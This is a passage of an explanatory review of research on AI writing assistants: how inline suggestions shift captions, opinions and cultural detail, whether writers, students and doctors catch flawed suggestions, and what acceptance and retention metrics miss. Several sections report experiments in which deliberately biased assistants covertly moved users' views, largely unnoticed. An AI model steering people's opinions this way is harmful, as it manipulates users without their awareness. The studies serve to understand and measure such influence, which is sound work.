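The caption experiment by Arnold and colleagues shows how even single-word suggestions can affect content. Its 109 participants each wrote 12 captions for photographs on a touchscreen keyboard. The keyboard always showed three suggested words for four of the captions, showed none for another four, and showed them for the remaining four only when the language model was confident enough, which was about half the time.

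A word counted as predictable if it was among the model's three suggestions before the writer had typed its first letter. This test was applied to every caption, including those written without suggestions, so it measures how predictable the text is, regardless of how people entered it.

| Suggestions | Predictable words per caption | Unpredictable words per caption | All words |
|---|---|---|---|
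| Never shown | 7.9 | 6.7 | 14.6 |
| Always shown | 8.3 | 5.6 | 13.9 |
| Shown only when confident | 7.5 | 5.8 | 13.4 |

When suggestions were always visible, captions contained about one fewer unpredictable word. The model was trained on other captions and had no access to the photographs, so it suggested what people usually write about pictures.

Arnold and colleagues propose two explanations. A writer may replace a specific word with a suggested one, such as "hitter" with "man", or she may skip a word. For example, someone about to type "green tennis court" sees "tennis" among the suggestions, taps it, and leaves out "green". Of the captions written without suggestions, 69% had at least one place where the keyboard would have offered the next word too early in this way. Captions written with suggestions also seemed to contain fewer adjectives, especially colours, although the researchers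 looked for this only after seeing the main results.

Saving effort doesn't fully explain the pattern, because people wrote the longest captions when they had to type every letter. If they had only wanted to do as little as possible, those captions should have been the shortest.

It's less clear whether the captions got worse. The instructions asked for specific and accurate descriptions, so a missing colour may be a loss, but they also encouraged people to be concise, and nobody rated the captions. Suggestions reduced typing errors. Of the 124 captions with a typo, 73 came from the third of captions written without suggestions. People also preferred having suggestions. Asked which keyboard had been most helpful for accuracy, specificity and speed, they chose the one that always showed suggestions 206 times and the one without any 20 times.

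Suggestions can also change the tone of a text. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which people wrote more positive reviews with an assistant skewed towards praise, and more negative ones with an assistant skewed the other way. Arnold and colleagues point out that their own earlier experiments had no group without suggestions, so they could show that the two kinds of suggestion had different effects, but not how far either moved people from what they would have written alone.

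People may not notice such a skew. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), people reviewed films with a biased assistant, and those whose opinion matched the bias generally missed it. One participant thought the suggestions were negative because the system knew the film was bad. In one case, the suggested text made a writer realise that the review was too negative, which looks more like reminding than anchoring.

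### Opinions about social media

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others had an inline assistant based on GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue that social media is either good or bad. Participants could not see these instructions, which the software repeated just before their latest sentence because the model's suggestions otherwise tended to agree with people who argued the opposite.

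Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. The favourable assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence argued that social media is good, and the critical assistant roughly doubled the odds that it argued that social media is bad. The average opinion in each assisted group's text differed from the unassisted group's by an effect size of 0.5.

The participants' own opinions also moved, though by less. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone (*d* = 0.22). The critical assistant moved opinion in the other direction by a similar amount (*d* = 0.19). Effects of this size are hard to see in individuals. When two groups differ by 0.2, a random person from the more favourable group has a more favourable view than a random person from the other group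 about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

Because the researchers assigned the assistants at random, prior agreement can't explain these differences. Convenience explains part of the change in the writing. The assistants moved the text of people who finished in under 160 seconds by 0.38 on a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good for society), and the text of people who took four to six minutes by 0.20. People were not randomly assigned to these speed groups, and accepting many suggestions is itself a way to finish quickly, but the effect was not limited to people in a hurry.

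The difference appeared in the first sentence and stayed about the same as people read more suggestions. It should have grown if the assistant had won them over by argument. Jakesch and colleagues think people may partly have inferred their opinions from what they had just written, which psychologists call self-perception. Participants took the survey in the same session, so the experiment can't show how long the new opinions lasted.

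### Replaying the writing process

*Reactive Writers*, by Advait Bhat and colleagues, examines how this influence comes about. The researchers had 19 people write on the same question with the same kind of one-sided assistant, then interviewed them while replaying a recording of the session. They paused the recording at each suggestion to ask what the person had been thinking.

Many participants said the suggestions interrupted them. A suggestion appeared when a writer paused for a second or two, often to work out what to say next. One complained, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading." The researchers conclude that writers began considering whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of asking themselves what they thought about social media.

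Many participants accepted sentences they broadly agreed with, or at least didn't disagree with, even when they wouldn't have thought of the point themselves. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Fake news and harassment are real problems, so each suggestion was reasonable on its own, but together they changed the balance of the essay.

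People often edited accepted suggestions to sound more like themselves, but they tended to keep the main idea. One participant removed "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" because they were unsure whether the benefits outweighed the harm. This weakened the claim but kept it in the essay. The same participant then added personal experiences to explain an accepted sentence about connecting people around the world. Additions like these make the original idea harder to remove, because the writer would also have to delete or rework the sentences that support it.

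A suggestion could still influence writers who rejected it. Two participants who disagreed with the favourable assistant wanted to argue against what it had suggested. Their essays expressed their own opinions, but the assistant's suggestions determined the topic they argued about.

The researchers then looked for the same pattern in 1,291 sessions from the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, including 462 in which people wrote without AI. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from suggestions but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. The median participant took 25% of their text from suggestions and finished 10% sooner.

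Reading suggestions took up much of the difference. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds per essay. The researchers calculated that they would have been visible for 72 seconds in sessions without AI, because people pause to think anyway, so the extra 40 seconds or so is a cautious estimate of the time people spent considering them. The saving can be larger with a better model and shorter delays. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o, people took 42% to 53% of their text from suggestions and finished 30% to 35% sooner.

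### Topics in the text people wrote themselves

The researchers used a language model to sort the suggestions and essays into 20 topics, so that they could trace ideas as well as words. The critical assistant made many suggestions about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and its users wrote more about these topics than people without AI. Users of the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections and keeping in touch with friends and family.

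The topic of addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the finished text. Text on this topic that people typed themselves made up 7.5%. Across all topics and both assistants, a topic's share of the suggestions accounted for 85% of the variation in its share of the finished text and 51% of the variation in how much people wrote about it themselves.

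The 85% applies to averages for 40 combinations of topic and assistant, not to the share of an individual's writing that suggestions determined. Some topics would also be common in both suggestions and essays without any influence between them, because they are obvious things to say about social media.

For individual writers, each additional suggestion on a topic was associated with 4.4 more words about it in the essay, or two more in a separate calculation that excluded accepted text. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the essay by about 4, and the odds that the writer typed something about it by 1.65. If 20% of people would otherwise have written about a topic, these increases would correspond to 50% including it in their essays and 29% typing something about it.

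Some of this relationship probably runs the other way, because the assistant continued whatever the writer had typed. A person who brought up addiction would then see more suggestions about it. The researchers acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal". The comparison between randomly assigned groups is stronger evidence that the assistants changed which topics people wrote about. How much of the self-written text they changed is less certain.

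### People who accepted nothing

A larger study by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, extended the research to topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that more than 2,500 people took part in two experiments. Those who wrote with a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote without one. This included people who had accepted none of its suggestions.

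People who accepted no suggestions are not a random sample, so comparing them with everyone who wrote alone is imperfect, but the bias probably makes the effect look smaller. In the earlier experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less. If that was also true here, those who accepted no suggestions would have started out further from its position.

The study also tested whether the assistant had only reminded people of arguments. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, inline suggestions had more effect than the same arguments shown as a static list. Reminding is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and something about seeing the arguments while writing must matter. Anchoring could explain this, but so could self-perception, or people reading a suggestion at the cursor more attentively than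 a list.

Naaman told Scientific American that the team had warned participants about the bias before or after they wrote, but that "nothing helped".

Naaman co-wrote this study, the 2023 experiment, *Reactive Writers* and the study by Agarwal and colleagues, so much of the evidence comes from one network of researchers. *When Stereotypes GTG* cites work by another team that also found that suggestions affected writers' opinions, especially when the suggestions were whole paragraphs.

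*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), a smaller and more recent experiment, found weaker effects. Its 47 participants wrote with and without seeing an AI suggestion, and the researchers measured how closely their texts resembled the AI's. Vocabulary overlap rose from 9.3% to 10.8% (*d* = 0.29), which was barely statistically significant, and the increase in similarity of meaning could be due to chance. The clearest change was in sentiment about particular aspects of the subject, where agreement with the AI rose from 4% to 9% (*d* = 0.44).

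These effects came mostly from an analytical task, in which the AI supplied a complete answer. In a creative task, the AI offered only a framework to build on, and only sentiment changed significantly. Complete answers may influence people more than partial ones, but the other differences between the tasks could also explain the result.

### Indian and American writers

Agarwal and colleagues studied an assistant that was not deliberately biased, unlike those in the opinion experiments. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to email their boss asking for two weeks' leave. Some wrote alone, while the others received suggestions from GPT-4o.

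The researchers measured how similar the essays were by converting each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. Identical texts score 1. The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 when nobody had AI and 0.54 when everyone did (*d* = 0.44).

To see which group's writing had moved towards the other's, the researchers compared essays by assisted Indians with those by unassisted Americans, and essays by assisted Americans with those by unassisted Indians. Using AI brought Indian writing closer to unassisted American writing by an effect size of 0.22, and American writing closer to unassisted Indian writing by 0.12. The direction is plausible, but the evidence is less precise than the very small reported *p*-values suggest, because each essay was part of dozens of comparisons that the statistical tests treated as independent.

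A different test gave a similar result. A simple statistical model correctly identified the writer's country for 91% of the essays written without AI and 84% of those written with it. For the emails, which rarely mention anything specific to a country, accuracy fell from 83% to 60%, only slightly above the 55% that always guessing "Indian" would have achieved on the assisted emails. Better grammar does not appear to explain the change, because suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

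Two Indian participants' descriptions of Diwali show some of the lost detail. One, who wrote without AI, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. The other, who wrote with AI, accepted phrases about "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which would suit almost any festival.

The suggestions had less effect on the subjects people chose. The assistant always suggested pizza or sushi first for a favourite food, and Christmas first for a festival. Three Indians chose sushi with AI and none did without it, but the share who wrote about Christmas hardly changed (12.5% without AI and 13.9% with it). Most people typed past the first suggestion and named what they liked. Writers may find it easier to resist a suggestion when they know the answer than when they are looking for a way to describe it.

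As the first section noted, the Indian participants accepted a larger share of suggestions than the Americans. But they gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted, and their writing moved further from its usual style. A product team could easily mistake their higher acceptance rate for a sign that the assistant suited them better.

### Is influence a problem?

None of this proves that suggestions do harm. Colleagues, books and editors also influence what people write, often for the better. A participant in *Reactive Writers* would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the assistant, and may have written a better essay by including those topics. The writers in that study also generally felt in control. They could reject any suggestion or change it later, and one denied having been influenced because they had turned some suggestions down.

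That sense of control is partly justified, because people could reject any suggestion and did reject sentences they disagreed with. But the assistant had selected the ideas they could choose from. Rejecting some suggestions doesn't show that the rest had no effect.

People also often don't notice this kind of influence. In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of participants who shared the assistant's views noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those with opposing views. About 20% of those with opposing views thought the assistant had affected their argument.

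That experiment also gives a reason to doubt that better ideas explain the effect. Each person used a randomly assigned assistant, and the two groups ended up with different opinions on the same question. Each group may have read good arguments, but they were mostly for one side, and few people realised this. A writer who knew that her assistant was set up to praise social media would have reason to look for opposing arguments before making up her mind.

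Commercial assistants are not normally set up to argue a case, so they probably affect opinions less than assistants that are, and for routine messages the effect may not matter. An omitted detail can still matter when many people omit the same one. A writer who describes Diwali as a time for family has said something true and may be happy with the sentence, but if millions of people accept similar sentences, readers learn less about how Diwali differs from other festivals.

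### What the software records

An acceptance count records that a writer inserted a suggestion but not what she would have written without it, so very different effects look the same in the data.

| What the writer does | What the software records |
|---|---|
| Accepts a sentence she was about to type | One acceptance |
| Accepts a point she had not considered | One acceptance |
| Accepts "tennis" and leaves out "green" | One acceptance |
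| Rejects a suggestion, then makes the same point in her own words | One rejection |
| Rejects a suggestion, then argues against it | One rejection |
| Rejects a suggestion and forgets it | One rejection |

If its logs include the text, a company could compare suggestions with later sentences to find cases where writers rejected a suggestion but then took up its topic, as *Reactive Writers* did. It would still need a group that wrote without suggestions to know how many of those topics people would have raised anyway.

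The text can also change when the acceptance rate hardly does. In the study by Gao and colleagues, some participants saw a chart of the AI's "values" before writing, which showed GPT-4o's answers to 15 survey questions, such as how important family, work and religion are. These participants took 24% of their text from suggestions, compared with 36% for those who had not seen the chart, and their essays were less alike (average similarity of 0.46 instead of 0.53). Their acceptance rate was 7.7% instead of 8.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

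The chart did not work every time. Two other groups answered the survey questions themselves before seeing the AI's answers, and in those groups neither the share of text from suggestions nor the similarity of the essays fell significantly. The successful version's results may therefore be partly due to chance. But a product team that tested the successful version and looked only at the acceptance rate would have concluded that the chart made no difference.

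## Do people check the suggestions they accept?

When a writer accepts a wrong suggestion, such as a reference that doesn't exist, the acceptance rate counts it as a success. Usage logs don't record which suggestions were right, so they can't be used to measure how often this happens. Researchers can measure it by planting errors, so that they know in advance which suggestions people should reject.

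They can then calculate discrimination, which is how much more often people accept sound suggestions than flawed ones:

Discrimination = acceptance rate for sound suggestions − acceptance rate for flawed suggestions

A writer who accepts 90% of sound suggestions and 20% of flawed ones has a discrimination of 70 percentage points. A writer who accepts everything or rejects everything has a discrimination of zero.

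### Eight suggestions, half of them flawed

*Think Before You Accept* used this method with students in a data science course at an American university. The students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for using data to test their position in a debate about teaching. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then suggested eight revisions to each proposal. The researchers had set it up to produce four sound suggestions and four flawed ones. One flawed suggestion offered an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references. Another recommended an irrelevant source of data, a third drew an illogical conclusion from possible results, and the fourth advised placing the main hypothesis after lengthy background. Students saw all eight together, with a note that AI content can include mistakes.

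The researchers randomly assigned students to different ways of responding to suggestions. In one group, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion separately. In another, 64 students did the same but also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| | Choice only | Choice with a written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
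| Overall acceptance rate (calculated) | 73% | 64% |
| Discrimination (calculated) | 16 points | 45 points |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

The students who had to give reasons made better decisions and had a lower acceptance rate. On average they accepted 1.6 of the four flawed suggestions, compared with 2.6 in the other group. Both groups accepted about the same number of sound suggestions. The students who gave reasons accepted each of the four flawed suggestions less often, so the result doesn't depend on one flaw that was easy to spot. A product team that compared the two versions by acceptance rate would have chosen the one in which students accepted more flawed suggestions.

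The overall rate fell only because so many of the suggestions were flawed. Current models make far fewer mistakes. If one suggestion in ten were flawed and students made the same choices, the acceptance rate would be about 79% without written reasons and 81.5% with them, so the students who made better decisions would have the higher rate. The two rates would be equal if about 17% of suggestions were flawed. The reversal depends on the five-point difference for sound suggestions, which could be due to chance, and people might check less carefully if errors were rarer. But it shows that better checking can raise or lower the acceptance rate.

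The students in the choice-only group who accepted all eight suggestions took a median of 53 seconds, or less than seven seconds per suggestion. The rest of the group took two minutes. Blanket acceptance explains only part of the problem, because the other students still accepted about 50% of the flawed suggestions, compared with just over 70% of the sound ones.

Among students who did not accept everything, writing reasons also raised the median time for the eight decisions from two minutes to almost five. Students who wrote reasons therefore spent about three more minutes and accepted one fewer flawed suggestion each. That seems worthwhile for a research proposal that would otherwise cite a nonexistent theory, but few people would put up with it in everyday email.

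The experiment can't show whether giving reasons in itself improved the students' decisions. They may have decided better because they spent longer, or because being asked for reasons made them suspect that some suggestions were bad. Suspicion alone would probably have made them reject more of the sound suggestions too, but they didn't. The researchers also didn't assess whether the revised proposals were better.

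### Right decisions for the wrong reasons

Many of the written reasons were shallow. Students who accepted flawed suggestions mostly gave vague approval, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Others applied a general rule without considering the particular case, including one who accepted the false theory because "extra evidence always nice". Some just repeated the benefits described in the suggestion, such as better flow.

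Students who rejected a flawed suggestion had not always noticed the flaw. Of those who rejected the false theory, 24 said it contradicted their hypothesis or was unrelated to it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. Only 14 students questioned whether the theory was accurate. One of them tried to verify it and concluded that even the journal's name sounded made up. Another student asked why anyone would include evidence against their own side. That student was right to reject the suggestion, but the same reasoning would rule out a genuine counterargument, which a good proposal might need.

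Discrimination can overstate how well people check suggestions, because a lucky rejection counts the same as an informed one. It can also understate how well they check. A researcher who reviewed 152 of the suggestions found problems in five that were meant to be sound, including one that proposed an unsuitable analysis. A student who spotted that problem and rejected the suggestion would have lost points.

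The students who recognised the false theory often knew something about theories of learning. The researchers suggest that asking for reasons may mainly help people who already know the subject. They couldn't test this because the activity was anonymous and they had no measure of what each student knew beforehand.

### Planted errors in code

Hutchison and colleagues built a code assistant called Clover for their study of 55 programming students. They made it occasionally suggest a line that did not fit what the student was trying to do, such as one that made a counter go down when it should go up. The students did not know about this in advance. They failed the check if they accepted the line and left it alone, and passed if they ignored it or changed it immediately after accepting it.

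Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with Tab also failed more of these checks. The correlation was 0.73, much stronger than any in the Copilot survey. This seems to show that people who accept a large share of suggestions are careless.

But part of that correlation comes from how the rates are calculated. The planted errors are among the suggestions students could accept, so accepting one raises both rates. More importantly, students will fail every check if they accept everything and pass them all if they accept nothing, whether or not they read the code.

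If three students accept 20%, 40% and 80% of the sound suggestions, and 10%, 20% and 40% of the planted errors, the two rates are perfectly correlated. Yet all three students are half as likely to accept an error as a sound suggestion, and the third, who accepts the most, has the highest discrimination, with a gap of 40 points between the two rates. Researchers would need to compare how often each student accepts planted errors with how often the same student accepts ordinary suggestions to find out whether frequent acceptance is a sign of carelessness.

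Accepting more suggestions had little to do with passing more tests. For accepting by Tab, the correlation was −0.10, which can't be distinguished from zero in a group of 55. Failing the checks was also only weakly correlated with the number of tests passed (−0.17). The task may not have separated students finely enough to reveal a stronger link, because 22 of them passed all 26 tests and others produced programs that did not run.

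Another possible reason is that programmers can check their work after accepting a suggestion. Students ran their code about 15 times on average, and each run showed them which tests failed. Those who ran it more often tended to fail more of the planted checks but pass slightly more tests. Hutchison and colleagues suggest that some students accepted suggestions quickly and relied on running the code to find mistakes.

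That strategy is riskier in prose, because nothing fails when an email gives the wrong date. The mistake stays until someone notices it, and that person may be the recipient.

### Language learners and wrong corrections

Someone writing in a foreign language may not know enough to recognise a wrong correction. *Think Before You Accept* cites a survey of 156 students in Pakistan, 35% of whom said they accepted AI suggestions for their academic English without evaluating them critically.

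Du and Chen (2026), in *Exploring English for academic purposes learners’ engagement with ChatGPT-4 in academic writing*, recorded the screens of eight learners at a private institute in China as they revised their essays with ChatGPT. The learners accepted 246 of its 316 suggestions, or 78%. Individual rates ranged from 64% to 92%. The student with the highest rate accepted 24 of 26 suggestions and said all she had done was pay for a subscription and click "accept, accept". She called the process meaningless because she would make the same mistakes the next time she wrote.

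Another student accepted 78% of suggestions, the same as the average, but rejected advice to replace a dash with a colon after checking official sample essays, so this student was clearly checking at least some suggestions. Du and Chen did not grade the suggestions, so we can't tell which student made better decisions. If 24 of the first student's 26 suggestions were good, she could have accepted the right number without reading any of them.

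*Students’ psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback* reports that learners typically adopt about half of the suggestions from automated feedback systems. In one study it cites, learners corrected about 57% of the errors that Grammarly had marked. A low rate doesn't show that learners chose well. They may have ignored good corrections because there were too many, or because they didn't understand them.

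Some better evidence comes from Pigai, a Chinese website that marks English essays and proposes corrections. *From process to product* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study that measured how often Pigai's feedback was right and how often learners followed it.

| Type of feedback | Feedback that was correct | Feedback that learners followed |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, such as spelling and punctuation | 98% | 74% |
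| Grammar | 58% | 51% |
| Word combinations | 22% | 12% |

Learners followed the least accurate type of feedback least often, which suggests that they had some sense of its quality. But we can't tell from these figures which individual corrections they followed. Out of every 100 grammar corrections, 58 were right, 42 were wrong, and learners followed 51. Those 51 could all have been right, or they could have included all 42 wrong ones. Difficulty may also explain part of the pattern, since adding a missing comma is easier than rebuilding a sentence.

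Shen and colleagues studied 42 first-year students of English who used Pigai for a semester. They interviewed four of the students about their decisions, but did not measure how often students accepted wrong corrections. One of the stronger students was sure of his grammar and left a correct sentence unchanged after Pigai marked it as a fragment. One of the weaker students said she had revised everything marked with a warning sign. Two interviews are not enough to establish that weaker students generally do this, but if they do, wrong corrections will do the most harm to the students least able to recognise them.

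### Doctors and drafts for patients

Doctors checking an AI draft have the knowledge that language learners may lack. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, a second could edit a draft from GPT-4o, and a third could change the draft only by giving the model instructions. Some drafts contained errors, although the researchers had not planted any.

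The surgeons who could edit directly changed only 34 of 144 drafts (24%). One said he edited only where he strongly disagreed. He left in advice that patients could wash their hair after one week because it was "not completely wrong", though he would have told them to wait two. Another surgeon worried that the drafts "can manipulate our thinking".

A clinician in the Dutch hospital study by Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues was stricter about a similar difference. The draft advised a patient who had had norovirus to wait until three weeks had passed before sending in a stool sample. The clinician changed this to four weeks and explained what would happen if the result was high.

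Surgeons may have read the drafts they left unchanged. The average times imply that they spent about 21 seconds on each one, long enough to read its 50 or 60 words. They also caught some serious errors. Both surgeons who worked from one draft removed its claim that surgeons don't put a needle in the eye during the operation. In another draft, a surgeon corrected the advice to go without food for six hours beforehand, because two hours is enough for this operation.

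Other surgeons then rated the answers without knowing how their colleagues had produced them. They judged the assisted answers more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than those written from scratch. They rarely rated an answer harmful, doing so 14 times for answers written from scratch, seven times for directly edited drafts and five times for drafts changed by instruction. The answers written from scratch were very short, averaging 90 characters, and sometimes omitted important information. Accepting most drafts unchanged was therefore reasonable overall, even though it let through some advice that the surgeon would not have given.

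These were general questions with fairly standard answers. As the live trials described earlier showed, drafts for particular patients need more changes.

Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, examined which drafts clinicians chose in everyday work at Stanford. They built an AI checker for 59 kinds of error and ran it on 1,570 drafts, 132 of which clinicians had used. The checker found an average of 0.27 errors in the drafts clinicians used and 0.69 in those they discarded, so clinicians tended to choose the better drafts.

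Used drafts had fewer obvious flaws, such as an incomplete answer or the wrong patient's name in the greeting. A few subtler errors, including failure to direct a patient to more urgent care, were slightly more common in them. The Stanford researchers had expected this pattern, but the evidence that subtler errors were more common is very weak. The largest increase was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two of the 132 drafts.

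The checker was also unreliable. In a sample of 100 drafts, a physician found errors in 57 and the checker in only 36. The checker examined the drafts before clinicians edited them, so the study can't show how many errors reached patients.

*For the record*, a review of software that writes medical notes, points out that noticing something is missing is harder than correcting something on the page, so omissions are likely to slip through. It also reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations with AI-written notes, however, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each one.

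### Is fatigue to blame?

People use the word "fatigue" for several different explanations of why writers accept suggestions without checking them, and these explanations lead to different predictions. A writer may be tired, or so used to suggestions that she no longer pays attention to them. She may trust the assistant because it has usually been right. Or accepting everything may just be easiest, even when she is rested and has never used the assistant before.

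| Explanation | When people would miss more errors | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Late in a long session | A break |
| Habituation | After seeing many suggestions, even when rested | A change in how suggestions appear |
| Growing trust | After a run of good suggestions | Noticing a mistake |
| Low cost of accepting all | From the start | Making acceptance take more effort |

The acceptance rate alone can't distinguish suggestions that writers checked from those they accepted without checking. A tired writer might accept a whole list of revisions with one click but ignore inline suggestions because she doesn't want to read them. Her acceptance rate would rise in the first case and fall in the second, although she is paying less attention in both.

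A good test would plant errors at random points within a session and over several weeks, and record how many people noticed at each point. The studies above were not designed for this, so they provide only indirect evidence. For example, Hutchison and colleagues calculated one failure rate per student for a single programming task, and they recommend following students over several assignments.

#### The low cost of accepting all

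*Think Before You Accept* included a third group of 62 students to represent the usual design of commercial assistants. They first chose whether to accept all eight suggestions, reject them all or accept only some. A software fault made the later choices of those who picked "some" unusable, but the first choice was still valid. In this group, 32% accepted everything, compared with 31% in the group that had to decide on each suggestion separately.

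The researchers had expected blanket acceptance to fall when people had to decide on each suggestion separately. It didn't, which suggests that the convenience of a single button was not the main cause. But clicking "accept" eight times is still much easier than judging eight suggestions, so the result doesn't rule out that people accepted everything to save effort.

Having to give reasons made it more work to accept every suggestion, and only 16% of students did so. This was about half the rate in the choice-only group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Some students met the requirement easily by giving the same short reason several times. Those who accepted everything took about two minutes, compared with almost five for the others in their group.

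The Indian surgeons' behaviour also shows that effort depends on more than time. They took 85 seconds on average to change a draft by instruction and 50 seconds to edit it directly, yet they changed more drafts by instruction (35% compared with 24%). They also rated giving instructions as less mentally and physically demanding than editing the text themselves.

#### Tiredness

Reviewing the suggestions could hardly have tired the students who accepted all eight in under a minute. Writing might have tired them, though the average student had spent only about 12 minutes on the draft.

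Students could still have become less attentive as they read down the list. Everyone saw the suggestions in the same order, with the flawed ones third, fourth, sixth and eighth, slightly later on average than the sound ones. Each flawed suggestion also had a different kind of flaw, so the effect of its position can't be separated from how hard the flaw was to spot. Random ordering would have made it possible to separate the two.

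Du and Chen's students were preparing for exams and typically studied for more than eight hours a day, so tiredness may have contributed to the "accept, accept" approach. But the study did not compare their decisions at different times of day. The Copilot data on working hours don't help here because they don't cover errors.

#### Habituation

If people pay less attention to suggestions as they get used to them, their behaviour should change over weeks of use. Shen and colleagues measured what share of Pigai's corrections students followed in their first, third and fifth essays. The weaker students followed 74%, 65% and 70%, and the stronger ones 76%, 68% and 64%.

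Neither group accepted a larger share of corrections as the semester went on. Some of the change in acceptance rates could come from easily corrected spelling and punctuation mistakes becoming less common. But the pattern is similar without those mistakes. The weaker students followed 64%, then 59%, then 60% of all other corrections, and the stronger students followed 71%, then 67%, then 61%.

These figures are evidence against students gradually coming to accept everything, at least over five essays. They are weaker evidence about attention, because students who follow fewer corrections may be judging them more carefully or ignoring more of them. The researchers propose that the stronger students lost motivation because they had less left to gain, and that inaccurate feedback also discouraged them. Five essays in a semester also give students far less exposure to suggestions than an inline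 assistant, which can show hundreds in a day. Some people interviewed for *Reactive Writers* had stopped reading whole suggestions. This could be a sign of habituation, or they may have learned that they could judge a suggestion by its first few words.

#### Growing trust

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment on trust by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

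The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

All of the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment doesn't show how much, if at all, this made them more likely to follow the wrong ones. To measure the effect of growing trust, researchers would need a second group that saw wrong suggestions from the beginning.

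Trust doesn't always grow with use. After a semester of using Pigai, the stronger students in the study by Shen and colleagues rated it 2.4 out of 5 on average for improving their writing, while the weaker students rated it 3.7. Both of the stronger students who gave interviews doubted that it could help them much.

If trust does grow, a better assistant can leave more errors in the text. Suppose 10% of an assistant's suggestions are wrong, and a careful writer accepts all the sound ones and catches 80% of the errors. Out of 100 suggestions, she accepts 90 sound ones and two wrong ones. A new model then cuts the error rate to 4%, but she trusts it so much more that she catches only 20% of the errors. She now accepts 96 sound suggestions and an average of 3.2 wrong ones. Her acceptance rate has risen from 92% to 99%, but she lets through 60% more errors.

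She may still be right to check less. If careful checking takes an extra five seconds per suggestion, it adds more than eight minutes per 100 suggestions. With the old model, she would catch six more errors in that time, or about 83 seconds per error. With the new one she would catch only 2.4, or about three and a half minutes per error. Whether the extra checking is worth her time depends on the harm an error would do, which is usually small in a note to a colleague but can be serious in advice to a patient.

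## Do retention and engagement measures fill the gaps?

An error that a writer accepts without noticing usually stays in the text, so text retention counts it as a success, just as the acceptance rate does. The other companion measures don't detect it either. Each measure corrects a fault of the acceptance rate, such as ignoring the length of suggestions, but has faults of its own.

### Text that stays

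People often accept a suggestion before deciding whether they want it. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion and put off thinking about it. When they did, they checked it immediately afterwards 53% of the time. An acceptance count doesn't reflect the result of that check, but text retention can.

*Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to define a stricter acceptance rate. Lightspeed writes code in Ansible, a language for automating computer management. The user describes a task in a few words, and Lightspeed suggests about six lines of code. Under the "strong acceptance rate", an accepted suggestion counts only if the user does not delete it, edits less than half of it and does not change its critical part, the name of the module that carries out the task.

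People who used Lightspeed on more than one day accepted 40,938 of 62,099 suggestions, or 66%. They later deleted 7,436 of the accepted suggestions, rewrote at least half of another 2,713 and changed the module in 306 more, which leaves a strong acceptance rate of 49%. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that some people accepted suggestions because the grey text was hard to review, then deleted them after a closer look. Measuring satisfaction by acceptances alone would count those people as satisfied.

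The stricter rule also excludes some good suggestions. Users edited the module name in 1,710 accepted suggestions, but in 346 of these they only replaced the official name with a shorter form. An email assistant would have the same problem if its makers treated the greeting as critical and a writer changed "Dear Dr Patel" to "Hi Anita".

Writers keep nearly all the AI text they accept. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) reports that writers deleted 7.2% of the characters an AI had inserted and 9.6% of those they had typed themselves. Programmers kept only 13.7% of accepted completions intact and discarded 62.2%. Programmers may discard more because they have to revisit faulty code when it fails, whereas a weak sentence produces no error message.

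The contrast is probably smaller than it looks. The prose figure counts characters, but the code figure counts whole completions, so changing one character in a 50-character line of code makes the whole line count as altered. The people, tasks and suggestions also differed. The writers may have been right to keep the text, because they had paused to consider short suggestions before choosing them. A 93% retention rate could mean that writers chose well or that they never reread what they had accepted.

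A low retention rate is just as hard to interpret as a high one, since people also rewrite text that gave them a useful start. That may be why retention was so weakly related to how productive Copilot's users felt.

### How long and how exactly

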